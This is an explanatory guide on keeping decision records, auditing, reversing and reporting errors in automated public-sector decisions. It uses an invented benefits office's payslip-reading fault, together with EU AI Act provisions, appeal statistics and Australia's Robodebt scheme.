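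The 40 cases are candidates for reopening, which is a separate step with its own rules. The office can't be sure it has found every case, because the new reader may have misread fortnightly payslips in some other way, and a search for monthly payslips marked "weekly" would miss those errors. To check, officers could compare the payslips with the extracted fields in a random sample of other decisions since 3 March.

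This investigation depended on the pay period and the payslips, which an office might easily fail to store. If the record had contained only the final income of 5,200 euros, the cleaner would have looked like someone with a good salary. With the pay period but no payslips, the office could not have separated the 120 cases from those of people who are paid weekly. The office should also keep a copy of the faulty version 4.2 after the provider repairs it, because further complaints may need to be investigated with it.

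### A common format for decision records

In many organisations, the data for one decision sits in several places. One program logs the model's output, another logs the rules, and the officer's reasons may be in an email. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026), an independent researcher, looked at more than 25 existing formats and found none that combined the model, the rules, the links between systems and the human oversight. The paper proposes a single format, the Decision Event Schema.

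The schema's six groups of fields cover the inputs and their sources, the logic applied, the other systems involved, the quality of the decision, any human override, and the time and order of events. When a person overrides the system, the record must include the original output, the new one, who changed it, when and why. The software then seals the record with a hash. If the office learns something later, such as the result of an appeal, it adds a linked record and leaves the old one unchanged.

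Only ten fields are compulsory in every record:

- the version of the schema
- the decision's identifier
- the type of decision
- the type of logic, such as rules or machine learning
- the output
- whether a person overrode the system
- the time
- the sequence number
- the hashes that link the record to the one before
- the level of detail

A lightweight record needs little beyond these ten fields. A sampled record adds the inputs and a summary of the logic, and a full record contains all six groups.

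A lightweight record would have been nearly useless to the cleaner, because it would have shown only that the office refused her on 10 April and that nobody overrode the system. Lightweight records suit companies that make thousands of small decisions a second, but the benefits office makes 10,000 a month and could store a full record for each.

The schema always requires a name and a reason when an officer overrides an output, but not when she confirms one. A refusal that an officer studied for half an hour could therefore look the same as one that nobody opened. The office could solve this by logging each confirmation as a human decision, for which the schema always requires a person and a reason. It would also have to add a field for what the officer saw.

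The evidence for the schema is still thin. Solozobov used published speed tests of secure logging systems to estimate whether software could write such records fast enough, but this doesn't show that an auditor with these records finds more faults. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) reports a pilot that ran the author's own tool, which is based on the schema, on the worked examples supplied with it. These were demonstrations rather than disputed decisions, and the preprints behind the method haven't been peer reviewed.

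In another paper, Solozobov rated different kinds of system by how many of the six groups they fill without extra tools. Systems with fixed rules fill five, combinations of rules and machine learning fill three, and machine learning with a human reviewer fills one. Systems in which several AI agents delegate work to each other fill none. The ratings are Solozobov's own judgments, and better logging would close some of the gaps. But an agent's reasoning is hard to fit into a format designed for one decision at one moment, and Mahale has proposed a separate standard for agents.

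### Record levels for AI agents

Mahale sets out a four-level scale for what a provider would have to record so that someone could later establish which step of an agent's work caused the result. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | What the record contains | What an auditor can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | General technical documentation, and whatever events the provider chooses to log | How the system works in general and whether it is running normally |
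| L1 | The order and type of the steps, their inputs and outputs, and the rule that turned them into a decision | What the agent did in this case |
| L2 | Also the source of each random choice, the model's probabilities, the software and hardware versions, outside data as the agent read it, and which tools are safe to run again | Whether changing one step changes the result while the rest stays the same |
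| L3 | Also an arrangement for keeping the whole record as long as the documentation, even if several companies hold parts of it, and rules for reporting uncertain results | Whether a claim about the cause stands up when somebody disputes it |

According to Mahale, most monitoring software already reaches L1, and the big step is from L1 to L2. A small example shows why the random choices matter. An agent takes four steps, each with a result of 0 or 1. Step 2 looks up a fact. Step 4 usually copies the result of step 2, but in one run out of ten it gives the opposite result. Steps 1 and 3 have no effect. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4.

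Suppose that steps 2 and 4 both came out as 1, so the outcome was 1. An auditor redoes step 1 and lets the agent continue from there with new random choices. The outcome falls to 0.5 on average, just as it does if the auditor redoes step 2 instead. The useless step 1 therefore looks as important as the decisive step 2, because redoing step 1 also redid every step after it.

The auditor can avoid this by reusing the original random choices in the later steps. Redoing step 1 then changes nothing, and redoing step 2 still lowers the average outcome to 0.5. But in the one run out of ten where step 4 does the opposite of step 2, the two always cancel out, and the outcome is 0.5 whatever step 2 does. The decisive step then appears to have no effect. Mahale concludes that a measured effect of zero in a single case doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant.

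A provider has to plan ahead to make decisions retraceable. Recording where each random choice came from takes almost no extra resources if the developers build it in at the start, but they cannot add it later. Storing the model's probabilities at every step is the most resource-intensive requirement. An organisation that rents a model may not be able to get either record from its provider.

Nobody has tested the levels in practice. Mahale derived them from the mathematics, checked the derivation on small invented examples, and published a plan for an experiment on a real system without carrying it out. To find the payslip fault, the benefits office needed an L1 record, the version numbers and a working copy of the old software. It didn't need L2's random choices or probabilities, because its document reader gives the same result every time. It would need more if it replaced the reader with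 a language model that chose which documents to open.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and monitor both the system after its release and its use. Mahale points out that none of these purposes requires a provider to log which component determined a particular decision. The Act specifies the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, so a benefits system could comply even if its logs would never have revealed the payslip fault.

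Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Providers must keep the general technical documentation for ten years. If the cleaner had complained after eight months, an office that kept its logs for only the minimum period might have had a full description of the system but no record of her case. These duties will apply to benefits systems from 2 December 2027.

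Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but not how the system arrived at its output. Mahale argues that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, which would leave 16 months in which people can demand an explanation but nobody has to keep the logs behind it. A deployer might reply that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed, so the right has little to apply to yet. The courts may have to settle this.

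The GDPR already goes further for decisions that are fully automated. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

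An organisation can give such an explanation only if it can rerun the case with one input changed, or at least calculate the effect. A useful explanation for the cleaner would be, "Our software read your monthly pay as weekly pay. With the correct figure, you would have received support." Without the transformed input, the office could only have told her that her income was too high.

Technical standards may eventually specify what the logs must contain. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to write one, but the request only requires them to cover everything in Article 12. Their draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026, marked as not yet a European standard. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* reports that the draft covers how to choose which events to log and what deployers need for monitoring.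 The draft's table of contents lists a section on the people who carry out reviews, but only for remote biometric identification.

The draft refers to an international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft but that neither standard was finished. An organisation buying a system now should therefore specify in its contract what the decision record must contain.

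### Keeping records while limiting personal data

The record that helped the cleaner contains her payslip, her address and her employer's name. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can also ask for their data to be erased, with exceptions such as when a law requires the organisation to keep it or when it is needed for a legal claim. Mahale wants agents' records to be kept for ten years, as long as the technical documentation, but acknowledges not having analysed how this fits with the GDPR.

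Solozobov's schema deals with the problem mainly by storing hashes in place of personal data. An auditor who later receives a payslip can calculate its hash and check that it is the same document. But a plain hash of an income hardly hides it, because anyone could hash every possible monthly income up to 10,000 euros in seconds and see which one matched. Solozobov's view that storing hashes satisfies the GDPR's rule on collecting no more than necessary is therefore doubtful. The office's search would also have failed with hashes, because nobody can tell from the hash of a payslip whether the payslip covers a week or a month.

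Deleting personal data from a log is also difficult if each entry contains a hash of the one before, because removing an entry breaks the chain of hashes. The usual solution is to keep personal data outside the chain, encrypted with a separate key for each person. When a person's data has to be deleted, the organisation destroys their key, which makes the data unreadable and leaves the chain intact. A regulator might also want the organisation to delete the encrypted file, which it can do without affecting the log.

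It makes sense to keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. The version log contains no personal data about applicants, so the office can keep it while the system is in use and for years afterwards. It could keep the payslips until the appeal deadline has passed and any complaint is closed, and the extracted fields, such as the pay period, somewhat longer. Only people who investigate complaints or faults should have access to them. Officers deserve some protection too, since a log of every screen they open could easily be used to monitor how fast they work.

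Suppose the office discovers the payslip fault only after it has deleted the payslips. It can still list everyone whose pay period the new reader recorded as "weekly" and ask the refused applicants among them to send another copy. This would bother some people who really are paid weekly, and some applicants would never reply. An office has to weigh these drawbacks against the risk of storing every applicant's payslips for ten years.

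## Reviewing and reversing decisions already made

The office in the invented example found its payslip fault because the school cleaner complained. The software had wrongly refused 39 other people, most of whom would probably never have complained. An organisation can find wrong decisions that have already taken effect by waiting for complaints and appeals, auditing a random sample, or searching for every case that a known fault may have affected.

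| | Complaint or appeal | Random audit | Search for a known fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What starts it | The person affected objects | A fixed schedule | Somebody learns of a fault |
| Whom it misses | People who don't object, including nearly everyone who gained from the error | Most people outside the sample | People harmed by a different fault |
| Who reviews | Usually a colleague of the first decision-maker, sometimes a tribunal | An auditor from inside or outside the organisation | Usually the organisation and its provider, one of which may have caused the fault |
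| How they review | Often by deciding the case afresh | Usually by checking the record for errors | By correcting the faulty step and working out the result again |
| Usual remedy | Reversal and back payment for that person | Correction of the cases in the sample, and an estimate for the rest | Reversal and back payment for everyone affected, and suspension of the faulty program or rule |
| Payslip refusals found, out of 40 (invented) | 4 | About 2 | All 40, if the search covers the whole fault |

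Deciding a case afresh can give a different result from checking the original decision for errors. Suppose an applicant forgot to attach her March payslip and the office refused her support for that reason. An auditor who checks the refusal against the file will find nothing wrong. On appeal she sends the payslip, and a caseworker who decides the case afresh approves the support. The office has reversed the decision although its staff and software made no mistake.

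### Complaints and appeals

If one in ten wrongly refused people appeals, about 4 of the 40 payslip cases come back to the office. If people decide independently, the chance that at least one of the 40 appeals is over 98%, so some caseworker will almost certainly see the fault. But four caseworkers may each correct one file without investigating further, while the other 36 people go without support. Appeals almost never reveal wrongful grants, since hardly anyone appeals against a decision in their own favour.

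People also need to know enough about a decision to contest it. Crick argues that notice, reasons, challenge and redress belong to the same system as monitoring and technical intervention. The cleaner would have little to argue with if her refusal letter said only "income too high", but she would see the mistake at once if it included the figure of 5,200 euros.

When the GDPR allows a fully automated decision because of a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention from the organisation, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automated decision instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards. A benefits office would usually depend on such a law, so the cleaner's right to appeal would come mainly from national rules. Article 22(3) doesn't require the reviewer to come from outside the organisation,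 and it doesn't suspend the decision during the review.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, is more detailed. Article 20 requires platforms, apart from small companies, to accept electronic complaints about their moderation decisions, free of charge, for at least six months after each decision. If a complaint shows that a decision was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means.

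People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. This is unusual because it lets them object to a decision in someone else's favour, which nobody can do about a wrongful grant in the benefits office. However, such complaints may often fail. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a written question to the European Commission, cites a test by the organisation HateAid of how platforms handle reports of illegal content. In that test, 24% of internal complaints about a negative decision succeeded in 2024 and only 7.2% in 2025. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports a preliminary finding that Meta's mechanism for challenging moderation decisions does not comply with the Act.

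A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent body under Article 21, although its decisions don't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists the disputes it accepts, including those over removed posts, suspended accounts and posts left up that may break the rules.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

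Platforms reverse a large share of the decisions users appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals since the DSA began to apply. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard adds up more recent figures from the reports the largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025.

US health insurers reverse an even larger share in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government health insurance that mainly serves older people. Patients in these plans need the insurer's approval before some treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the whole programme, while KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers only the largest insurers.

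| Appeals | Period | Number | Share reversed, fully or partly | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints to platforms in the EU | Since the DSA began to apply | 165 million | 30% | European Commission |
| Complaints to the largest platforms in the EU | Second half of 2025 | 45.3 million with a known result | 39.1% | Maynard |
| Disputes before independent bodies in the EU | Second half of 2025 | 7,770 decided | 85.5% | Maynard |
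| Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials | 2024 | About 470,000 | 80.7% | KFF |
| Appeals to the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, non-urgent requests only | 2025 | Not reported | 67% | KFF |

The two Medicare figures cover different insurers and requests, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% may not be a real change. Some platforms and insurers use AI to decide, but all these figures also include decisions that people made, so they are not a test of AI.

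Reversal rates on appeal also don't measure how often organisations decide wrongly, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. For example, Global Dating Insights, a trade news site, reports that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of these automated decisions. Yet by Maynard's figures, TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions that EU users complained about.

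The two TikTok figures may cover different periods and kinds of decisions, but both could be right. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 24,000 of them wrongly. Half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed complain, as do 14,000 of the 976,000 whose posts broke the rules. The platform gets 26,000 complaints and should accept 12,000 of them, or 46%, although only 2.4% of its removals were wrong. The reversal rate would also be 46% if 46% of removals were wrong and all users were equally likely to complain.

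Let e be the error rate, w the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, and r the share of rightly treated people who appeal. If the reviewers make no mistakes, then

reversal rate = e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × r).

The organisation knows the reversal rate but usually not w or r, so it can't calculate e.

Based on the 2024 Medicare figures, the share of denials that would have been overturned on appeal could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the 4.1 million denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed, or 9.3% of all denials. The low end of the range assumes that every denial nobody appealed would have survived an appeal, and the high end assumes that none would have. The figures don't cover treatments that insurers wrongly approved.

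Even a reversed denial may have been correct when the insurer made it, since the original request may have lacked documents, as KFF points out. Insurers may also have a reason to reverse denials. In Medicare Advantage, every case in which the insurer upholds its denial automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and the plan's star rating can fall if the reviewer disagrees.

The results also vary by type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports findings by the US health department's inspector general. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of denials for skilled nursing facilities, and 95% of those appeals ended in approval. For long-term care hospitals, they appealed 36% of denials, and 36% of those appeals ended in approval. The first denial delayed such care by five to six days on average, which a successful appeal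 can't undo.

A low reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. YouTube reversed only 9.6% of the decisions users complained about. This may be because its first decisions were good, because many users filed hopeless complaints, or because its reviewers rarely correct mistakes. The independent bodies decided against the platforms much more often, but they get only about one dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decide. Maynard notes that the data can't show whether stronger cases reach these bodies or whether platforms are too lenient when they review their own decisions.

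### Random audits

An auditor who draws cases at random finds wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals, without relying on complaints. Suppose all 40 payslip refusals are among one month's 8,000 high-confidence decisions, and the invented office audits 400 of these. Each refusal has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 40 are left out is about 0.95^40, or 13%, and the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 87%.

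The office's ten spare checks a day cover only 200 cases a month, which lowers the chance to about 64%. To audit 400, the office would have to use two months of spare checks or pay for extra hours. It could also sample only refusals. If 1,600 of the 8,000 decisions were refusals, a sample of 400 refusals would include about ten of the payslip cases, but the auditor would learn nothing about wrongful grants.

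A wrong decision in the sample only helps if the auditor notices the error. If she notices 70% of errors, the chance that she notices at least one payslip case in a sample of 400 falls from 87% to about 76%. If her screen doesn't show the payslips, she will notice none of them.

Suppose the auditor finds 8 errors among the 400 decisions, and a second officer confirms them. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 3.9%. That means between about 70 and 310 errors among all 8,000 decisions. If she found 14 errors the next month, the increase could easily be due to chance.

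The interval accounts for chance in which cases she sampled, but not for errors she missed when reading them. If the true rate is 2% and she catches 70% of errors, she will report 1.4% on average. A larger sample doesn't correct this. With 4,000 decisions, she would find about 56 errors and report an interval of about 1.1% to 1.8%, which looks precise but excludes the true rate.

The office can correct for this if it has measured her detection rate with planted errors. Dividing the 8 errors by 0.7 gives about 11, which raises the estimated rate to 2.9%. Alternatively, two auditors can read the same cases independently. If each finds 6 errors and 4 of these are the same, the first auditor found two thirds of the second one's errors. The first auditor's 6 errors are then probably about two thirds of all the errors in the sample, which would make the total about 9. This estimate is still too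 low if both auditors tend to miss the same errors, which reviewers' biases make likely.

The auditor should not work on the queue she audits, and a computer should draw the sample, because a manager who picks the files can leave out the embarrassing ones. (The audited cases can also serve as training examples, which a later section covers.)

### Putting things right for people who never complained

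Once the invented office had traced the cleaner's refusal to the document reader, it could search for the other 39. Such a search can find everyone the fault affected, but the office and its provider decide how widely to search, and both may prefer a short list. Someone independent should therefore check a few cases just outside the search, such as those with fortnightly payslips.

The office should first stop the fault from producing more refusals. It can go back to the old version of the reader or hold every refusal with a weekly pay period until an officer has checked it against the payslip. Either option suspends the faulty step for everyone, whereas an appeal changes only one person's result.

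Next, the office reopens the 40 refusals. If the appeal deadline has passed, it needs a legal power to change a decision that nobody has challenged. The office should calculate back payments from the date support would have started, and check people's current circumstances before it decides about future months. If rent support is 300 euros a month and the office finds the fault after four months, it owes each person 1,200 euros, or 48,000 euros in total. If it paid only the 4 who appealed, it would still owe the other 36 people 43,200 euros.

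All 40 should get a letter that explains what went wrong, even those who have moved away or found a better job. The 80 people whose result didn't change also need a correction, because their files still contain an income figure more than four times the real one, and another program might use it later.

Correcting a wrongful grant is harder, because the person may have spent the money in good faith. If the law allows it, the office could give notice and then stop future payments without demanding the past ones back.

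Suspending a decision during an appeal lets a tenant keep her existing support until a caseworker reviews her case. The cleaner had no support to keep, so she would need a quick review or a provisional payment.

### Robodebt

If a rule is unlawful and the organisation keeps it, correcting the cases of people who complain doesn't help anyone else. This happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The scheme used simple arithmetic instead of AI, but an AI system can apply an unlawful rule just as consistently.

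*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), explains how Robodebt worked. The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the calculated income was higher, the person had to explain the difference. Anyone who didn't provide enough information owed a debt.

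Suppose someone earned 13,000 dollars from July to December, then lost her job and lived on benefits until June. She correctly reported zero income in each of those 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging spreads the 13,000 dollars over all 26 fortnights of the year, at 500 dollars each, so she appears to have hidden 500 dollars in every fortnight she was on benefits.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, an earlier judgment in the same case, Murphy (2021) found that this problem should have been obvious, because many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. The court declared such debts invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person earned a steady income. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. It had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from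 about 433,000 people, and recovered about 751 million from 381,000 of them. It took some of that money from people's later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

People could challenge their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that decided cases afresh. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten, by then the minister responsible for government services, says the tribunal rejected averaging in 424 cases, and that the government running the scheme neither appealed these decisions nor changed its policy. Shorten was attacking his political opponents, but Beach also found that the government continued despite numerous tribunal decisions and legal advice that averaging was unlawful.

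Those 424 cases amount to about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt. The government also kept the decisions out of public view by not appealing. According to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the cases would have become public if a department had taken them to the tribunal's second tier.

Even inside the government, the tribunal's decisions didn't necessarily reach the people who needed them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch said her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions a year. That is only about 33 per employee each year, so volume alone hardly explains the problem. But even if each employee read 33 unrelated cases, somebody would still have to notice that many of the decisions rejected the same rule.

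A random audit might not have stopped the scheme either. An auditor who checked whether the software had averaged the tax data correctly would have found that it had. She would have needed people's fortnightly payslips to see that the debts were wrong, and the Social Security Act to see that the rule was unlawful.

The class action began on 19 November 2019, and that month the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it decided to reduce to zero all debts based even partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. That decision also covered people who had never complained.

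Compensation took much longer. In 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of about 112 million dollars, and saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and the people affected added a claim that officials had deliberately or recklessly abused their powers. In June 2026 Beach approved a further 475 million dollars, and wrote that no amount of money could make up for the suffering. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued under the scheme.

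This time, people had to register to get compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026, though the court later accepted registrations until 15 May. About 125,000 people registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That is far fewer than the 433,000 with unlawful debts, although the two groups may not match exactly. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who chose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who chose an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

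The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. The agency should stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, the commission said, unless a law expressly allows collection. In the invented office, the first recommendation would bring four appeals about monthly payslips to someone who can order a search for the other 36 people.

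## Getting errors to the team that can fix them

After the office in the invented example has paid all 40 people, the document reader is still faulty. The caseworker who handled the school cleaner's complaint knows about the fault, but the provider, who alone can repair it, doesn't yet.

### From an override to an error report

When the caseworker reverses the refusal, the software should prompt her for a reason. With only a text box, she may write "income wrong" while a colleague with the same kind of case writes "new evidence". A short list of reasons works better: a document is missing, a figure doesn't match the document, the label doesn't fit the figures, the rule is out of date, or something else. These reasons describe what she saw, since she can't be expected to know the cause. The software should attach the decision record so she doesn't have to copy out the pay period and version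 number.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) is a good model for the rest of the report. The US road safety regulator sent it to Waymo in December 2025, after the company's driverless taxis had passed stopped school buses. For each incident, the regulator wanted to know the software version, how Waymo had learned of the incident, when the car had requested help from a remote assistant, and what had caused the incident. It also asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until at least 30 seconds after. For every change Waymo had made, it asked for the version numbers before and after, and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version.

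The officers override 339 outputs a month, and 31 of these overrides are wrong. Investigating all 339 at half an hour each would take about 170 hours, or three days of the whole team's time. Someone should therefore group the reports by reason, type of document and software version, and investigate a few from each group. For example, four reports of a figure that doesn't match a payslip, all from version 4.2 of the reader, would go in the same group even if four caseworkers wrote them.

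The number of reports is a poor guide to how serious a fault is. A misspelt street name in the office's letters might bring 40 reports, while the payslip fault brought 4. The office should judge a fault by how much harm one error does, how many cases it could affect, and whether it is still causing errors. If the fault is serious by these measures, someone needs the authority to stop the faulty step before anyone knows the cause.

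### Causes and owners

The next job is to find the cause, which decides who has to make the repair.

| Cause | Invented example | What points to it | Who repairs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input data | Many applicants upload the same payslip twice | The software read the documents correctly, but one is missing | The staff who design the form |
| Document processing | The reader takes "weekly hours" for the pay period | A stored field differs from the document | The provider's document team |
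| Model | The system refuses students whose income is below the limit | The fields and the rules are right, but the label is wrong | The provider's model developers |
| Prompt | Instructions tell a language model to count every deposit as income | Changing the instructions changes the result | Whoever wrote them, at the office or the provider |
| Threshold | Refusals with 90% confidence go out unread, and many are wrong | The score showed the doubt, but no officer got the case | The manager who sets the threshold |
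| Policy rule | The office still uses last year's income limit | The decision fits the stored rule, but the rule doesn't fit the law | The office's legal staff |
| Interface | The payslip link opens the wrong month | Many officers miss the same error on the same screen | The designers of the screen |
| Reviewer | An officer confuses gross and net pay | Other officers get the case right on the same screen | Her supervisor |

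An error can have several causes. The reader misread the cleaner's payslip, and officer 14 approved the refusal although her screen had a link to the payslip. The screen may make the link easy to overlook, so the office should show the screen to a few of her colleagues before blaming her, even though blaming her is the easiest way to close the report. One person should keep the report open until every repair works, because otherwise each team will regard it as finished when its own part is done.

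### Why diagnosis comes before retraining

The office could skip the diagnosis and send the provider its 40 corrected refusals as training examples. Each has a recorded income between 1,600 and about 6,900 euros and the corrected label "eligible". A model trained on these cases would learn to approve some people who are paid weekly and have high recorded incomes. It would compensate for the false incomes, but the document reader would keep producing them.

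Suppose another 60 applicants really are paid weekly and have the same recorded incomes. A cleaner who earns 1,200 euros a month and a technician who earns 1,200 a week now have identical records, with pay of 1,200, a weekly pay period and a monthly income of 5,200. Unless other data separates the two groups, the model makes 40 errors if it refuses all 100 people and 60 if it approves them all. More training can't help, because the reader has discarded the information the model needs. Once the provider repairs the reader, the 40 errors disappear without retraining. But a model that had learned to compensate for the misreading might still approve well-paid technicians after the repair.

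Some researchers have built tools for this kind of diagnosis. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies on machine-learning operations (MLOps), the work of deploying, monitoring and updating models. It describes a method that traces a change in the data through a causal map of the system. This can help developers tell an internal fault, such as a parsing error, from a real external change, such as a change of season, and so avoid needless retraining.

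The review found much less on how experts' judgments get back into a system. Many of the studies acknowledge that people should review outputs, but fewer offer a concrete way to assign responsibility or bring human decisions into the production workflow. Existing tools rarely connect monitoring, records and human accountability in a closed loop. The researchers mapped the studies to stages of development and made 34 entries for deployment but only one for data labelling, where experts' answers usually enter a model. Few studies followed a tool through long use in a real organisation. The two people who screened the full texts often disagreed at first about which studies qualified, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set from the 44 included here.

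### Testing and releasing the repair

The provider repairs the payslip reader in version 4.3. To test the repair, it needs the 120 misread payslips and perhaps 200 from people who are paid weekly. The weekly payslips are needed because a repair that recorded every payslip as monthly would still get all 120 right. Someone who earned 600 euros a week would then have a recorded monthly income of 600 euros instead of 2,600, and would wrongly get support.

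The test has to check the pay period as well as the final decision. Of the 120 misread payslips, 80 led to the same decision as a correct reading, so the broken version would pass two thirds of these cases if the test checked only decisions. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, also advises testing each stage separately. It recommends keeping a set of known cases and rerunning it after every change, since a new prompt that helps in 90% of cases can do damage in the other 10%. The tests should also run on a schedule, because a provider can change a rented model without renaming it.

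If version 4.3 reads all 120 payslips correctly, its failure rate on similar payslips could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. If the developers looked at 80 of the payslips while making the repair, only the other 40 are a fair test, and the upper limit rises to about 7%.

The provider could then release the new version to a tenth of the applications. A staged release quickly reveals a new fault that affects nearly everyone, but it is a poor way to confirm that a rare fault has been fixed. Even if all 120 misread payslips had arrived in a single month, a tenth of that month's applications would have included only about 12 of them. It helps to run both versions on the same files for a while and have someone read every payslip on which the two versions differ.

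After the full release, the office should keep comparing some of the payslips recorded as "weekly" with the originals. If the fault came back and caused only five wrongful refusals, and each person refused had a one in ten chance of appealing, there would be a 59% chance that none of them appealed.

The caseworker should then hear what caused the error, which version fixed it and how many other people it affected. She also needs to hear if her correction was wrong. If nobody ever answers her, she has little reason to fill in the next report carefully.

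### Reports that never reach the provider

The office has to send the payslip error report to the software company, and the report may never reach the team that can fix the error. If the contract treats only outages as faults, the company's helpdesk may close the report because the payslip reader answered every request on time. Confidentiality rules may keep the office from sending payslips, and the company may refuse to disclose what it changed in version 4.2. The logs may also be incomplete, so that neither side has the recorded pay period.

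These obstacles affect other customers too. Suppose 25 offices use version 4.2 and each has wrongly refused 40 people. If one office works around the fault without reporting it, the other 24 still have 960 wrongful refusals between them. Reporting the fault would allow the provider to repair the reader for everyone and warn the other offices to search their records.

An office can settle much of this in the contract before it buys the system. The contract should name who receives reports of wrong outputs and how soon they must reply, list what each side logs, and require the provider to tell all its customers about confirmed faults. Since the payslip's layout caused the error, the office could avoid sending personal data by making a payslip with the same layout and an invented name. This wouldn't work for a fault that depends on one person's history. In medicine, organisations can also pool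 their results. One study in the review by Nirujan and colleagues describes an American College of Radiology registry that monitors how imaging AI performs in practice.

### What the law requires companies to report

The AI Act requires some of this exchange for high-risk systems. Article 72 obliges providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. Under Article 26(5), deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using it.

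Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must investigate the causes together with any deployer that reported the problem.

Article 73 requires providers to notify the authorities of a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes before informing the authorities.

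The payslip fault might not count as a serious incident. The term covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights. Forty wrongful refusals under national benefits law may fit none of these, unless, for example, the errors amounted to discrimination or someone became seriously ill after losing her home. If the fault isn't a serious incident, the office has only its general duty to inform the provider "where relevant". That duty has no fixed deadline, so the contract should set one. The duties in Articles 20 and 26 have been postponed to December 2027. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter of the Act, so their starting date is uncertain, as it is for the right to an explanation.

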